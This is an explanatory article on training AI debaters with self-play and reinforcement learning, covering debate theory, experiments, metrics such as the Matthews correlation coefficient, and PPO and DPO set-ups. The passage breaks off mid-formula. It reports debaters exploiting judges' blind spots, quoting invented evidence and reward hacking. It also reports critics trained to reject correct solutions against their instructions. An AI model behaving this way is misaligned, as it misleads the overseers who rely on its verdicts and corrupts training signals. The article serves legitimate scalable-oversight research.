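# Training AI debaters by self-play and reinforcement learning, and what it does to their judges

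## What it means to train a debater

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers a person cannot easily check. Two models argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Proponents hope that a judge who has watched each side attack the other will reach the truth more often than the same judge would alone. Researchers can stage a debate by instructing two existing models to argue. They can also train models to debate by running the game many thousands of times and adjusting the models after each batch of verdicts so that they get better at winning. A model could get better at winning without getting better at showing a judge the truth, and researchers have run experiments since 2023 to find out how closely the two skills are related.

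### One question, two debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither debater has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to weigh every reason for and against both places, such as the beaches and the February weather, because the debaters pursue a single line of contention.

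If Bob is right about the passport service and Bali is the better choice, a verdict for Bob is correct. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over many questions like this one, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

Reinforcement learning uses those verdicts to change the models. After each debate, every debater receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour) to make statements that led to a higher reward than usual more likely. Bowman (2023) described a simple version of the reward in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this research. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. In self-play, Alice and Bob are two copies of the same model, so whatever one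 learns, the other learns too. The judge's weights usually stay fixed, and researchers then call it a frozen judge. Irving and colleagues gave an early argument for not training the judge alongside the debaters, which was that doing so would require already knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

Consultancy, a comparison that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes Alice and has Bob argue for Bali whether or not Bali is the better answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

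If a judge gives way whenever a debater quotes an official-sounding waiting time, real or invented, a debater in training may sooner or later quote an invented one, win, and collect the same reward as for a true objection. This is judge exploitation, which means raising reward through the judge's systematic errors instead of through better answers or arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general term "reward hacking" for it. The errors have to be systematic because a debater can learn to cause a mistake that reliably follows a certain kind of sentence, but not one that the judge makes at random.

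### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe a game with five steps. Both debaters see a question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". Finally, each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning in a zero-sum game, where one debater's gain is the other's loss.

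Debate was proposed as a training procedure, meant to shape the answers a model gives when no one argues back. Once training is over, the model can state its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues took the idea of self-play from programs that had learned Go and chess that way, and they saw two advantages in it. The opponent gets harder to beat at the same rate as the player improves, which gives a natural sequence of lessons. Two copies of one model are also about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

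The debaters in this game don't have to lie. A lawyer or a competition debater argues for the side they are given, but these debaters choose what to defend and may both defend the same position. Several later experiments assigned the sides instead.

The case for expecting much from debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a time that stays manageable as problems get larger) and returns yes or no. If H answers a question q by itself, written H(q), the answers are limited to what H can work out. If a model proposes an answer x and H only checks it, written ∃x H(q, x), the model can find answers that H could not have found, though H must still be able to recognise them. With an opponent, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning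 that Alice wins if there is some x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent gives. Each further turn enlarges the class of questions that debate can settle. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes lie below one million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half, and after about twenty halvings they disagree over a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime. Irving and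 colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. It assumes optimal play and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step, and neither assumption holds when a language model argues before a fallible reader.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports only one experiment with machine debaters, and it was small. Two players, using tree search and no learning, revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a fixed classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

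"Multi-agent debate" can also mean a cooperative process in which a group of models compare their reasoning over several rounds to reach better answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* trains models on such discussions by teaching them to prefer the reasoning behind the group's majority answer. The aim is better reasoning, and there is no weaker judge to persuade or opponent to defeat.

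### Two predictions about what training rewards

The optimistic case rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who opens with a false answer is easy to refute and loses more often than it wins, so reinforcement learning makes false openings rarer. As the debaters get better at finding flaws, smaller untruths start to lose debates too. Training would then tend towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing only its own, in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, read the proposal the same way and asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to check.

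Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later gave a formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). For any problem that has a debate protocol of the kind they define, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even when its computing time is limited. They use this result to justify training by self-play. But the judge in their theorem is a verifier that follows the protocol exactly, and it is disputed whether a person or a language model comes close enough to that.

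The pessimistic case is that the reward depends only on who convinces the judge, so a debater can earn it by exploiting the judge's blind spots, quite possibly more easily than by arguing soundly. Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves, citing belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob might reply correctly and still lose. Irving and colleagues also conceded that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They thought that trying to fix this by rewarding both debaters when both act honestly would make things worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

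The worry remains. Bowman asked whether human judges have blind spots that instruction cannot remove, and thought the evidence was poor either way. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, notes that both the UK AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

There is now some direct evidence that judges make such errors even when the debater has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, needless jargon, padding or anchoring (leaning on whatever the reader heard first). The rewritten side sometimes accused the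 culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Pooled over all four devices, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the effect was not statistically significant for any single device. The debaters were not in training, and the study used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models. This screening makes the result a poor guide to ordinary debates, but it may make the result a better guide to debates between trained debaters, since training also reinforces whatever has worked on a judge.

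*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a related concern mathematically, that learning through debate can lose accuracy out of proportion to the noise in the verifier's feedback.

Both cases predict that trained debaters will win more often against their earlier selves. They differ over judge accuracy, and a rough formula helps to show how. Write the judge's leaning towards the correct answer as

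E + T_c − T_w

where E is what the evidence and the real arguments contribute, T_c is the effect of tricks used on behalf of the correct answer, and T_w the effect of tricks used on behalf of the wrong one. The judge gets the question right when the total is positive.

If refuting a lie is the easier job, training mainly increases E, and judge accuracy rises as the debaters improve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds the condition that the models' skill at refutation has to keep pace with their general skill at argument.

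If blind spots dominate, training mainly raises the two T terms. If both sides become equally good at tricks, these terms cancel on average but still vary from one debate to the next. The larger they grow, the less E matters, so accuracy falls towards 50%, no better than a coin toss. If tricks work better for falsehoods, perhaps because a liar can pick whichever claim the judge already half believes, accuracy could fall even lower. Arnesen and colleagues make the mildest version of this argument, that rewarding an easy strategy whose persuasiveness is unrelated to truth should not improve accuracy.

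One training run could show both patterns. Accuracy might rise while the debaters learn to cite evidence, then fall once they discover a trick. A run that ended before the fall would give misleadingly good results. Irving and colleagues also described a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying. Accuracy would then rise and fall without settling.

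### Why prompted debates cannot decide between them

A prompted debate asks a model to argue without training it further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses such debates to test whether a weak judge's verdict would make a better reward label after a debate than after reading the answer alone. It finds that debate improves the label only where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result describes the reward at the first step of training. The two predictions concern what happens over the hundreds of steps that follow, as the models change in response to that reward.

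A prompted test can miss tactics that training may find. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a manipulative phrase reliably wins over the judge and that the untrained model produces it in one debate out of 100,000. An experimenter who runs 500 prompted debates has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. A training run of 100 steps with 500 debates each has 50,000 debates, which raises the chance to about 40%, even if nothing else makes the phrase more likely during training. Once the phrase appears and wins, the algorithm raises its probability, so it can become more common in later debates. Training can also reach such a phrase gradually, through milder versions that each win slightly more often than the last.

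Best-of-N sampling draws N speeches from the model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This applies some of the same pressure as training without changing any weights. It can only select from speeches the original model already writes fairly often, so its results are better evidence about early training than about late training.

Prompted models also bring habits from their earlier training. A model that has learned to be truthful may argue for a false answer less persuasively than it could, and the judge's success would then be due partly to that habit and partly to the game. Irving and colleagues saw the same problem with human debaters, who may prefer to tell the truth, and suggested assigning sides at random so that one of them has to lie. With models, reinforcement learning works against the habit itself, because a debater that lies unconvincingly earns less reward than one that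 lies well.

Only training runs that update the debaters can test the predictions, and the published results are mixed. Arnesen and colleagues found a small rise in judge accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that debate training on maths problems reduced exploitation of the judge only after they limited the length of the critic's speeches.

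## Choosing the debate format and the measure of success

Arnesen and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, then checked whether the judge picked the right one. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training runs, let one copy of the model write its own solution, had another copy attack it, and checked whether the solutions got better. To compare such results, we need to know who chose the answers, who spoke last and what the experimenters counted as success.

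### Who decides what to defend

With assigned sides, the experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer and give each debater one of the answers to defend. Arnesen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and paired the correct answer with the wrong option that annotators had marked as the best distractor. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes verdicts easy to score, since exactly one debater is right and a judge who guesses scores 50%.

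Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their pixel experiment, but they wanted debaters to choose their own sides during training. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a model trained to play as well as possible would become honest.

Assigning sides forces one debater in every debate to argue for a falsehood, and rewards it for making that falsehood convincing. In self-play the same weights play both sides, so the model spends half its speeches practising this. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their sides partly to avoid training them explicitly for deception. A model that is always told what to defend also gets no training in deciding which answer to give.

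When both debaters choose which answer to defend, neither is forced to lie, but they often have nothing to debate. Two copies of a model given the same maths problem tend to write essentially the same solution. They then agree, if the rules let them, or argue over details that don't affect the answer.

Debaters assigned opposing sides can still end up making the same claim. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement about a little-known technology and the other a false one. They worried that models trained to be truthful would exploit loose wording until both were saying the same thing. One false statement was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research. A debater could defend some version of that while admitting that such aircraft already existed.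 The researchers therefore required the debater to argue consistently from a broader falsehood, that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

Another way to produce disagreement is to split the roles, so that a proposer writes its own solution and a critic attacks it. This format suits open-ended problems because nobody has to supply candidate answers. It also trains the proposer on the task that users will later give it.

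However, the critic may now be the one forced to mislead. In the 2026 runs, the proposer's reward, r, was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. When the solution was correct, the critic could increase its reward only by getting the judge to reject it. Kenton and colleagues had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It frequently conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and they concluded that the reward had overridden the instruction.

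*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a milder rule, under which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. Its models were only prompted, so it is unclear how critics trained under that rule would behave. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, the results were no better than without a critic.

Assigning sides also affects how debate compares with consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have given. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from assigning the consultant its answer.

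In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared a consultant defending the model's own choice with a debate in which one debater, the protagonist, defended that choice and the other took the opposite side. They reused debates with assigned sides and treated as the protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer the model gave when asked directly.

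Judges noticed that the protagonist was wrong much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they did somewhat worse in debate when it was right. On questions about an article the judge could not see, judges were more accurate overall in consultancy, because the model had chosen correctly 88% of the time and a judge who trusted it was usually right.

For training, catching more errors may still be worthwhile even if it means rejecting some good answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds reward. That argument is weaker for algorithms that compare each attempt's reward with the average, because a right answer that is rejected can earn less than average and so become less likely.

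### Who speaks last, and how many times

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the speeches from earlier rounds.

Speaking last is an advantage in theory, because nobody can answer the final claim. In the six-pixel game, when the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest player won 90.4% of the time moving second and 87.4% moving first. The gap widened to 81.5% against 67.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit and could adapt its lie to the pixels already shown. Making debaters commit to an answer in advance removed most of the advantage of moving second in that game.

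*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calculates the advantage of arguing second in a simplified model where answers are numbers. Suppose the judge would settle on 50 if the debater arguing for the higher number spoke last, and on 40 if their opponent did. If two optimal debaters answer 48 and 42, the one who argues second can expect to gain 6, the distance between their answers. The smallest possible error in such a debate is 5, half the gap between 50 and 40. As a rule of thumb, if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from rewarding truth.

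The evidence from real judges is more mixed. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. But Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential debates in their 2024 tests.

Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies in case the order of speeches matters. Simultaneous speeches make the game symmetrical, though possibly noisier and harder to learn. Holding two debates with the order reversed also works, but it doubles the judge's reading. The third remedy is to offset the advantage with extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second, which requires a judge who can give graded scores.

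None of these formats fits a proposer and critic perfectly, since the critic needs a solution to attack. If the debate ends after the critique, the critic has the last word. Adding a rebuttal gives the proposer the last word, and adding a second critique returns it to the critic. In some training runs, the second critique led critics to endorse a solution at first and denounce it in their final speech.

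It is also unclear whether extra turns help. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one turn, before either debater could reply to the other, as after two. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* either. In these experiments, judges seem to have benefited from hearing a second party, but hardly at all from the debaters' replies to each other. This fits poorly with the theory, in which each extra turn lets debate settle harder questions.

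Training could change this if debaters learn to use their later turns better. The 2026 runs offer a little support for this. Adding a rebuttal brought no advantage with the usual judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer with a rebuttal than without one.

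### Measuring who wins

Training rewards winning, but a model's win rate against its current copy doesn't show whether it has become better at winning. In a symmetrical game, each copy wins about half the time regardless of the model's skill. If one copy is the proposer and the other the critic, a steady win rate may only mean that the model is improving at both roles at the same pace.

Cross-play avoids the problem by matching a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, against checkpoints from other points in training. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from the 2026 run with opponents saved 5% of the run earlier and later. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of the run, and critics improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the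 cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. But comparing checkpoints this close together could miss a slow cycle, in which each version beats the one just before it but the last version loses to the first.

Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament in which every checkpoint debated every other. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time. A debater won if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50% across the two debates.

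They then turned the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In its usual form, a player rated D points above its opponent has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points to about 76%. For each checkpoint, Arnesen and colleagues report the win rate that its rating implies against an average debater in the tournament.

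An Elo rating depends on the other players and on the judge. In the 2024 tests, judges from Google's Gemini family rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges favoured models from their own family. Elo ratings also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Splitting Elo ratings by side makes them more informative about truth. Kenton and colleagues treated each of five debaters as two players, one defending correct answers and one defending wrong ones. All five had a higher rating when defending the correct answer. If refuting lies gets easier as debaters get stronger, this advantage should grow with skill. It seemed to grow slightly on questions with a hidden article, but showed no clear trend on questions without one.

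### Accurate verdicts or accurate answers

Whether a more persuasive debater is also a success depends on what the debate is for. If a company uses debates to decide which AI-written software changes to accept, judge accuracy is what matters, because the company acts on the verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy in self-play, with each checkpoint debating a copy of itself. They counted a verdict as correct if the judge gave the right answer a probability above 50%. Much of the evidence about judge accuracy comes from questions like theirs, where the debaters can read a passage hidden from the judge.

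If a developer uses debates only to produce a reward during training, then discards the critic and the judge and gives users the proposer's answers, the proposer's accuracy is what matters. The judge's mistakes matter only through their effect on what the proposer learned.

A judge's accuracy can rise without its verdicts becoming more informative. A judge that accepts every solution is exactly as accurate as the proposer. If the proposer's accuracy improves from 70% to 90%, so does the judge's, even though its verdicts give no information about which solutions are correct.

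The proposer can also improve when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the critic is so intimidating that the judge accepts only 14 of the correct ones and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, the judge is right 41% of the time. But a correct solution is twice as likely to be accepted as a wrong one (20% versus 10%), so training can still push the proposer towards correct solutions. That might be acceptable to a developer who planned to discard the judge, but not to a company that relied on its verdicts.

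### The Matthews correlation coefficient

When most solutions are correct, accuracy flatters a judge that accepts nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 runs. It starts from four counts:

- TP, true positives: correct solutions that the judge accepts
- FP, false positives: wrong solutions that the judge accepts
- TN, true negatives: wrong solutions that the judge rejects
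- FN, false negatives: correct solutions that the judge rejects

The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 when the verdicts have no correlation with the truth. It is positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of the correct solutions than of the wrong ones. If the judge gives the same verdict every time, the denominator is zero, and the usual convention is to set the MCC to 0.

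This example again uses 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, so TP = 63, FP = 9, TN = 21 and FN = 7. The numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260, the denominator is √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 2,058, and the MCC is about 0.61.

Later, the proposer finds phrases that impress the judge, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, so TN = 3 and FN = 1. The numerator drops to 69 × 3 − 27 × 1 = 180, the denominator is √(96 × 70 × 30 × 4) ≈ 898, and the MCC is about 0.20. The table adds the case of the intimidating critic.

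| | Early in training | Proposer exploits the judge | Critic exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | 63 | 69 | 14 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | 9 | 27 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 72% | 96% | 17% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% | 41% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Proposer accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the proposer's reward is the acceptance rate, the reward rises from 72% to 96% while the solutions get no better. Training would appear to be going well to someone who watched only the reward. Judge accuracy falls to 72%, just above the 70% that accepting everything would score, and the MCC falls by two thirds. The judge at first accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but now it accepts 99% and 90%, so being correct gives the proposer little advantage.

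Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their runs as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training. This definition has the advantage of covering exploitation by either player, since the MCC falls whether the judge starts accepting too much or rejecting too much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* deals with the same imbalance through macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores for recognising correct and wrong solutions. In the example, macro-F1 would fall from about 0.81 to 0.50 when the proposer exploits the judge.

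The MCC can fall without any exploitation, because it also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. Suppose the judge keeps accepting 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones while the proposer improves from 70% to 90% accuracy. Judge accuracy rises from 84% to 88%, but the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.49. This effect probably matters little for the 2026 debate runs, where proposer accuracy rose from about 65% to a peak of about 75%. Over that range, the hypothetical judge's MCC would fall only from 0.62 to 0.60. When the proposer improves much more than that, researchers need to check the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions separately.

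## From the judge's verdict to a training update

Researchers need an answer key to calculate proposer accuracy or the MCC, so they can use these measures to check a training run but not to train the model. The training algorithm uses only the judge's verdicts. Researchers have to get a number from the judge, turn it into a reward, and decide how that reward changes the model's weights. The published projects differ on all three steps, and some of their conflicting results may be due to these differences.

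### Getting a number from the judge

A bare verdict leaves out a lot that a debater could learn from. Suppose a debater with a weak case writes two versions of a speech, and the judge gives the debater a 30% chance of being right after one and 45% after the other. The debater loses both times, so a reward based only on winning is the same for both speeches. A probability would distinguish them, provided the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct.

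Arnesen and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as their judge and found its probabilities unusable. When they asked it for a percentage, it was overconfident. They could also measure its confidence from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) before writing one. At the point where the judge names the winner, these show how likely it is to name each debater. In the original GPT-4-Turbo, they clustered near 0 and 1.

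GPT-4-Turbo also tended to agree with whoever was addressing it. It sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Even if it accepted all 50 true claims in every 100, it would also accept 22 false ones, so it could be correct in at most 78% of cases. This tendency matters less in a debate, where both sides benefit from it. But it would have made consultancy an easy baseline to beat, and Arnesen and colleagues wanted a harder one.

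They therefore fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier experiments with human judges. The model learned to predict each person's verdict and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Even after this training, the token probabilities for the debaters' names were a better guide to the model's confidence than the percentages it wrote, and these probabilities no longer bunched at the extremes. On transcripts held out from training, the fine-tuned judge was better calibrated and more accurate than the original.

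The judge learned from human verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong. Arnesen and colleagues knew the correct answers and could have used them as labels, but using human verdicts kept those answers out of the reward. In some training transcripts, the judge saw only the opening speech but had to predict what a person had concluded after the third. Arnesen and colleagues defended this mismatch by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and that the finished judge was well calibrated anyway.

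The judge trained on debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, but never on speeches by the debaters it would score. Its good calibration may not hold for a debater trained over hundreds of updates to produce speeches that this judge rates highly.

Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge without fine-tuning it, and it reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting a solution. They ran the whole judgment eight times and used the average vote as the reward, rather than the probability of the judge's final word, which mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning it has just written. Averaging makes the reward much less noisy. If the judge would accept a certain solution 60% of the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of eight has one of 0.17. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic errors, so a solution with a phrase that fools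 the judge every time would still get all eight votes.

### Turning the number into a reward

Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of the language model Claude 2 to debate at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and reported on the work in 2023. His reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. If C is the judge's probability for a debater's answer, counting only the two answers on offer, the difference works out as

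log(C / (1 − C))

which is the logarithm of the odds. For the judge in the earlier example, who is 75% confident in answer A, the two rewards are about 1.1 and −1.1.

Arnesen and colleagues used C itself. The two rewards rank speeches in the same order but space them very differently.

| Judge's confidence in the debater | Confidence as reward | Logit difference as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
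| 60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.60 |

The confidence reward rises slightly more when the judge moves from 50% to 60% than when the judge moves from 90% to 99%, but the logit reward rises almost six times as much for the second move as for the first. A debater trained on logits therefore has a strong incentive to keep pressing a case it has practically won, and an equally strong one to avoid losing badly when its case is weak.

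Arnesen and colleagues compared the alternative rewards by training one model on each for a single round. The model trained on the logit reward beat the untrained starting model in 76% of debates, and the model trained on the logarithm of C beat it in 79%. Both lost narrowly to the model trained on plain confidence, winning 42% and 41% of debates, so the researchers kept that reward. A fourth model, trained only on which of two speeches the judge preferred, did clearly worse than the logit and logarithm models. These win rates measure persuasion of the judge, not accuracy, so it is unclear which reward would be best for finding the truth.

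A reward can include more than the verdict. Radhakrishnan at first added a score from a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people like. With this addition the game is no longer zero-sum, because both debaters can gain by writing more likeable speeches. Later experiments at Anthropic showed that the verdict alone gave similar results.

Kenton and colleagues had to add penalties to their rewards of r for the proposer and 1 − r for the critic. They subtracted points from critiques and rebuttals that exceeded a word limit, in proportion to the excess, but set no limit for the proposer's solution. A player who failed to put its private reasoning in the required format received −1 in place of its whole reward, and a proposer who gave no final answer in the required form also received a fixed negative reward. The designers based these rules on their knowledge of what goes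 wrong, and the judge does not influence them.

### Proximal policy optimization

Radhakrishnan took his questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, reduced each to two answers, and hid the passages from the judge. Debaters marked their quotations, and a program compared each one with the passage and labelled it verified or unverified, so a miscopied quotation got the same label as an invented one. He told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

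One round of training went like this:

1. The program picks a question and writes two prompts, one for each answer.
2. The same model responds to both prompts. Neither response can refer to the other, because each debater makes one speech without seeing its opponent's.
3. The judge reads the question, the answers and both speeches, and the program records its logits for A and B.
4. The program stores two training examples. One contains the prompt for A, the speech for A and the reward for A, and the other contains the same things for B.
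5. The training algorithm adjusts the shared weights to make the better-rewarded speech more likely and the other less likely.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method. It normally starts by computing the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. This matters in debates with assigned sides because one debater usually has the worse case. Suppose the expected reward for arguing for answer A on some question is −2, and a new speech for A gets −0.5. The debater has lost, but the advantage is +1.5, so PPO makes the speech more likely. Without the comparison to the expected reward, training would mostly punish the model for being assigned the wrong answer.

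PPO also limits how far one batch of debates can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of a piece of text under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it, and let A be the advantage. PPO increases

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number, often 0.2. If A is positive, there is no further benefit from raising ρ above 1.2. If A is negative, there is none from pushing it below 0.8. In a language model the calculation applies to each token separately. The limit is useful in self-play because the opponent's speeches also come from the old weights. After a large update, the rewards in the batch would describe a game against an opponent that no longer exists.

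Before training with PPO, Radhakrishnan tested the same objective with best-of-N sampling. He scored each candidate speech against a dummy opponent that argued only that its answer was correct according to the passage. This was a crude stand-in for self-play, but the selected speeches won more debates as N increased, which suggested that the debater had something to learn from PPO.

In another version of the run, Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters, teaching it to predict the correct answer from the transcripts of a random fraction of debates. It also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without the speeches, to check whether the real judge was just memorising answers. Irving and colleagues had argued against training a judge this way because it requires an answer key. Radhakrishnan proposed starting with questions that have known answers, then freezing the judge and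 training debaters on a new kind of question. That would work only if what the judge learns about weighing arguments carries over to the new questions, which his runs didn't test because they stayed within QuALITY.

### Direct preference optimization with branching debates

Arnesen and colleagues chose direct preference optimization (DPO) over PPO because they found it easier to implement and tune. DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* lists its advantages as no separate reward model, no reinforcement learning loop, and a single loss to minimise. A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

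Their debater was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They used a version that another company had modified to read very long texts, because the stories could run to more than 10,000 tokens and the original model could handle only about 8,000. They first taught it to debate by imitation, using 564 speeches by people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from the strongest available set-up, in which it wrote 32 candidates and a judge picked the best. They also mixed in 1,716 examples of ordinary instruction-following so that the model would not lose its other skills. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for everything that followed.

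Debates branched to produce pairs of speeches. Each debate had two turns, with both debaters speaking simultaneously in each, and the program made one debater the target. On the first turn, the target wrote two alternative speeches and its opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the opening. The debate then continued separately from each version, and in each continuation the target again wrote two speeches and the opponent one. This produced four complete transcripts, and the judge gave its confidence in the target for each.

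Suppose the judge's final confidence is 85% and 75% in the two transcripts that begin with speech S, and 65% and 55% in the two that begin with the alternative speech S′. A second-turn speech appears in only one transcript, so its score is the judge's final confidence there. A first-turn speech appears in two, so its score is their average, which is 80% for S and 60% for S′. The debate has produced three pairs of alternative speeches: S and S′, the two that followed S, and the two that followed S′.

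The scheme compares speeches fairly because both speeches in a pair answer the same prompt for the same side and face the same opposing speech on that turn. But the first-turn scores are noisier than they look. A speech may score 0.80 only because the two sampled continuations happened to favor its side.

Arnesen and colleagues ran this procedure twice for every question, once with each side as the target. With two debates per question and three pairs per debate, the 1,252 questions gave them 7,512 pairs for each round of training.

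### How the preference target works

Ordinary DPO records only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was, so they turned the two scores into a target probability:

P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

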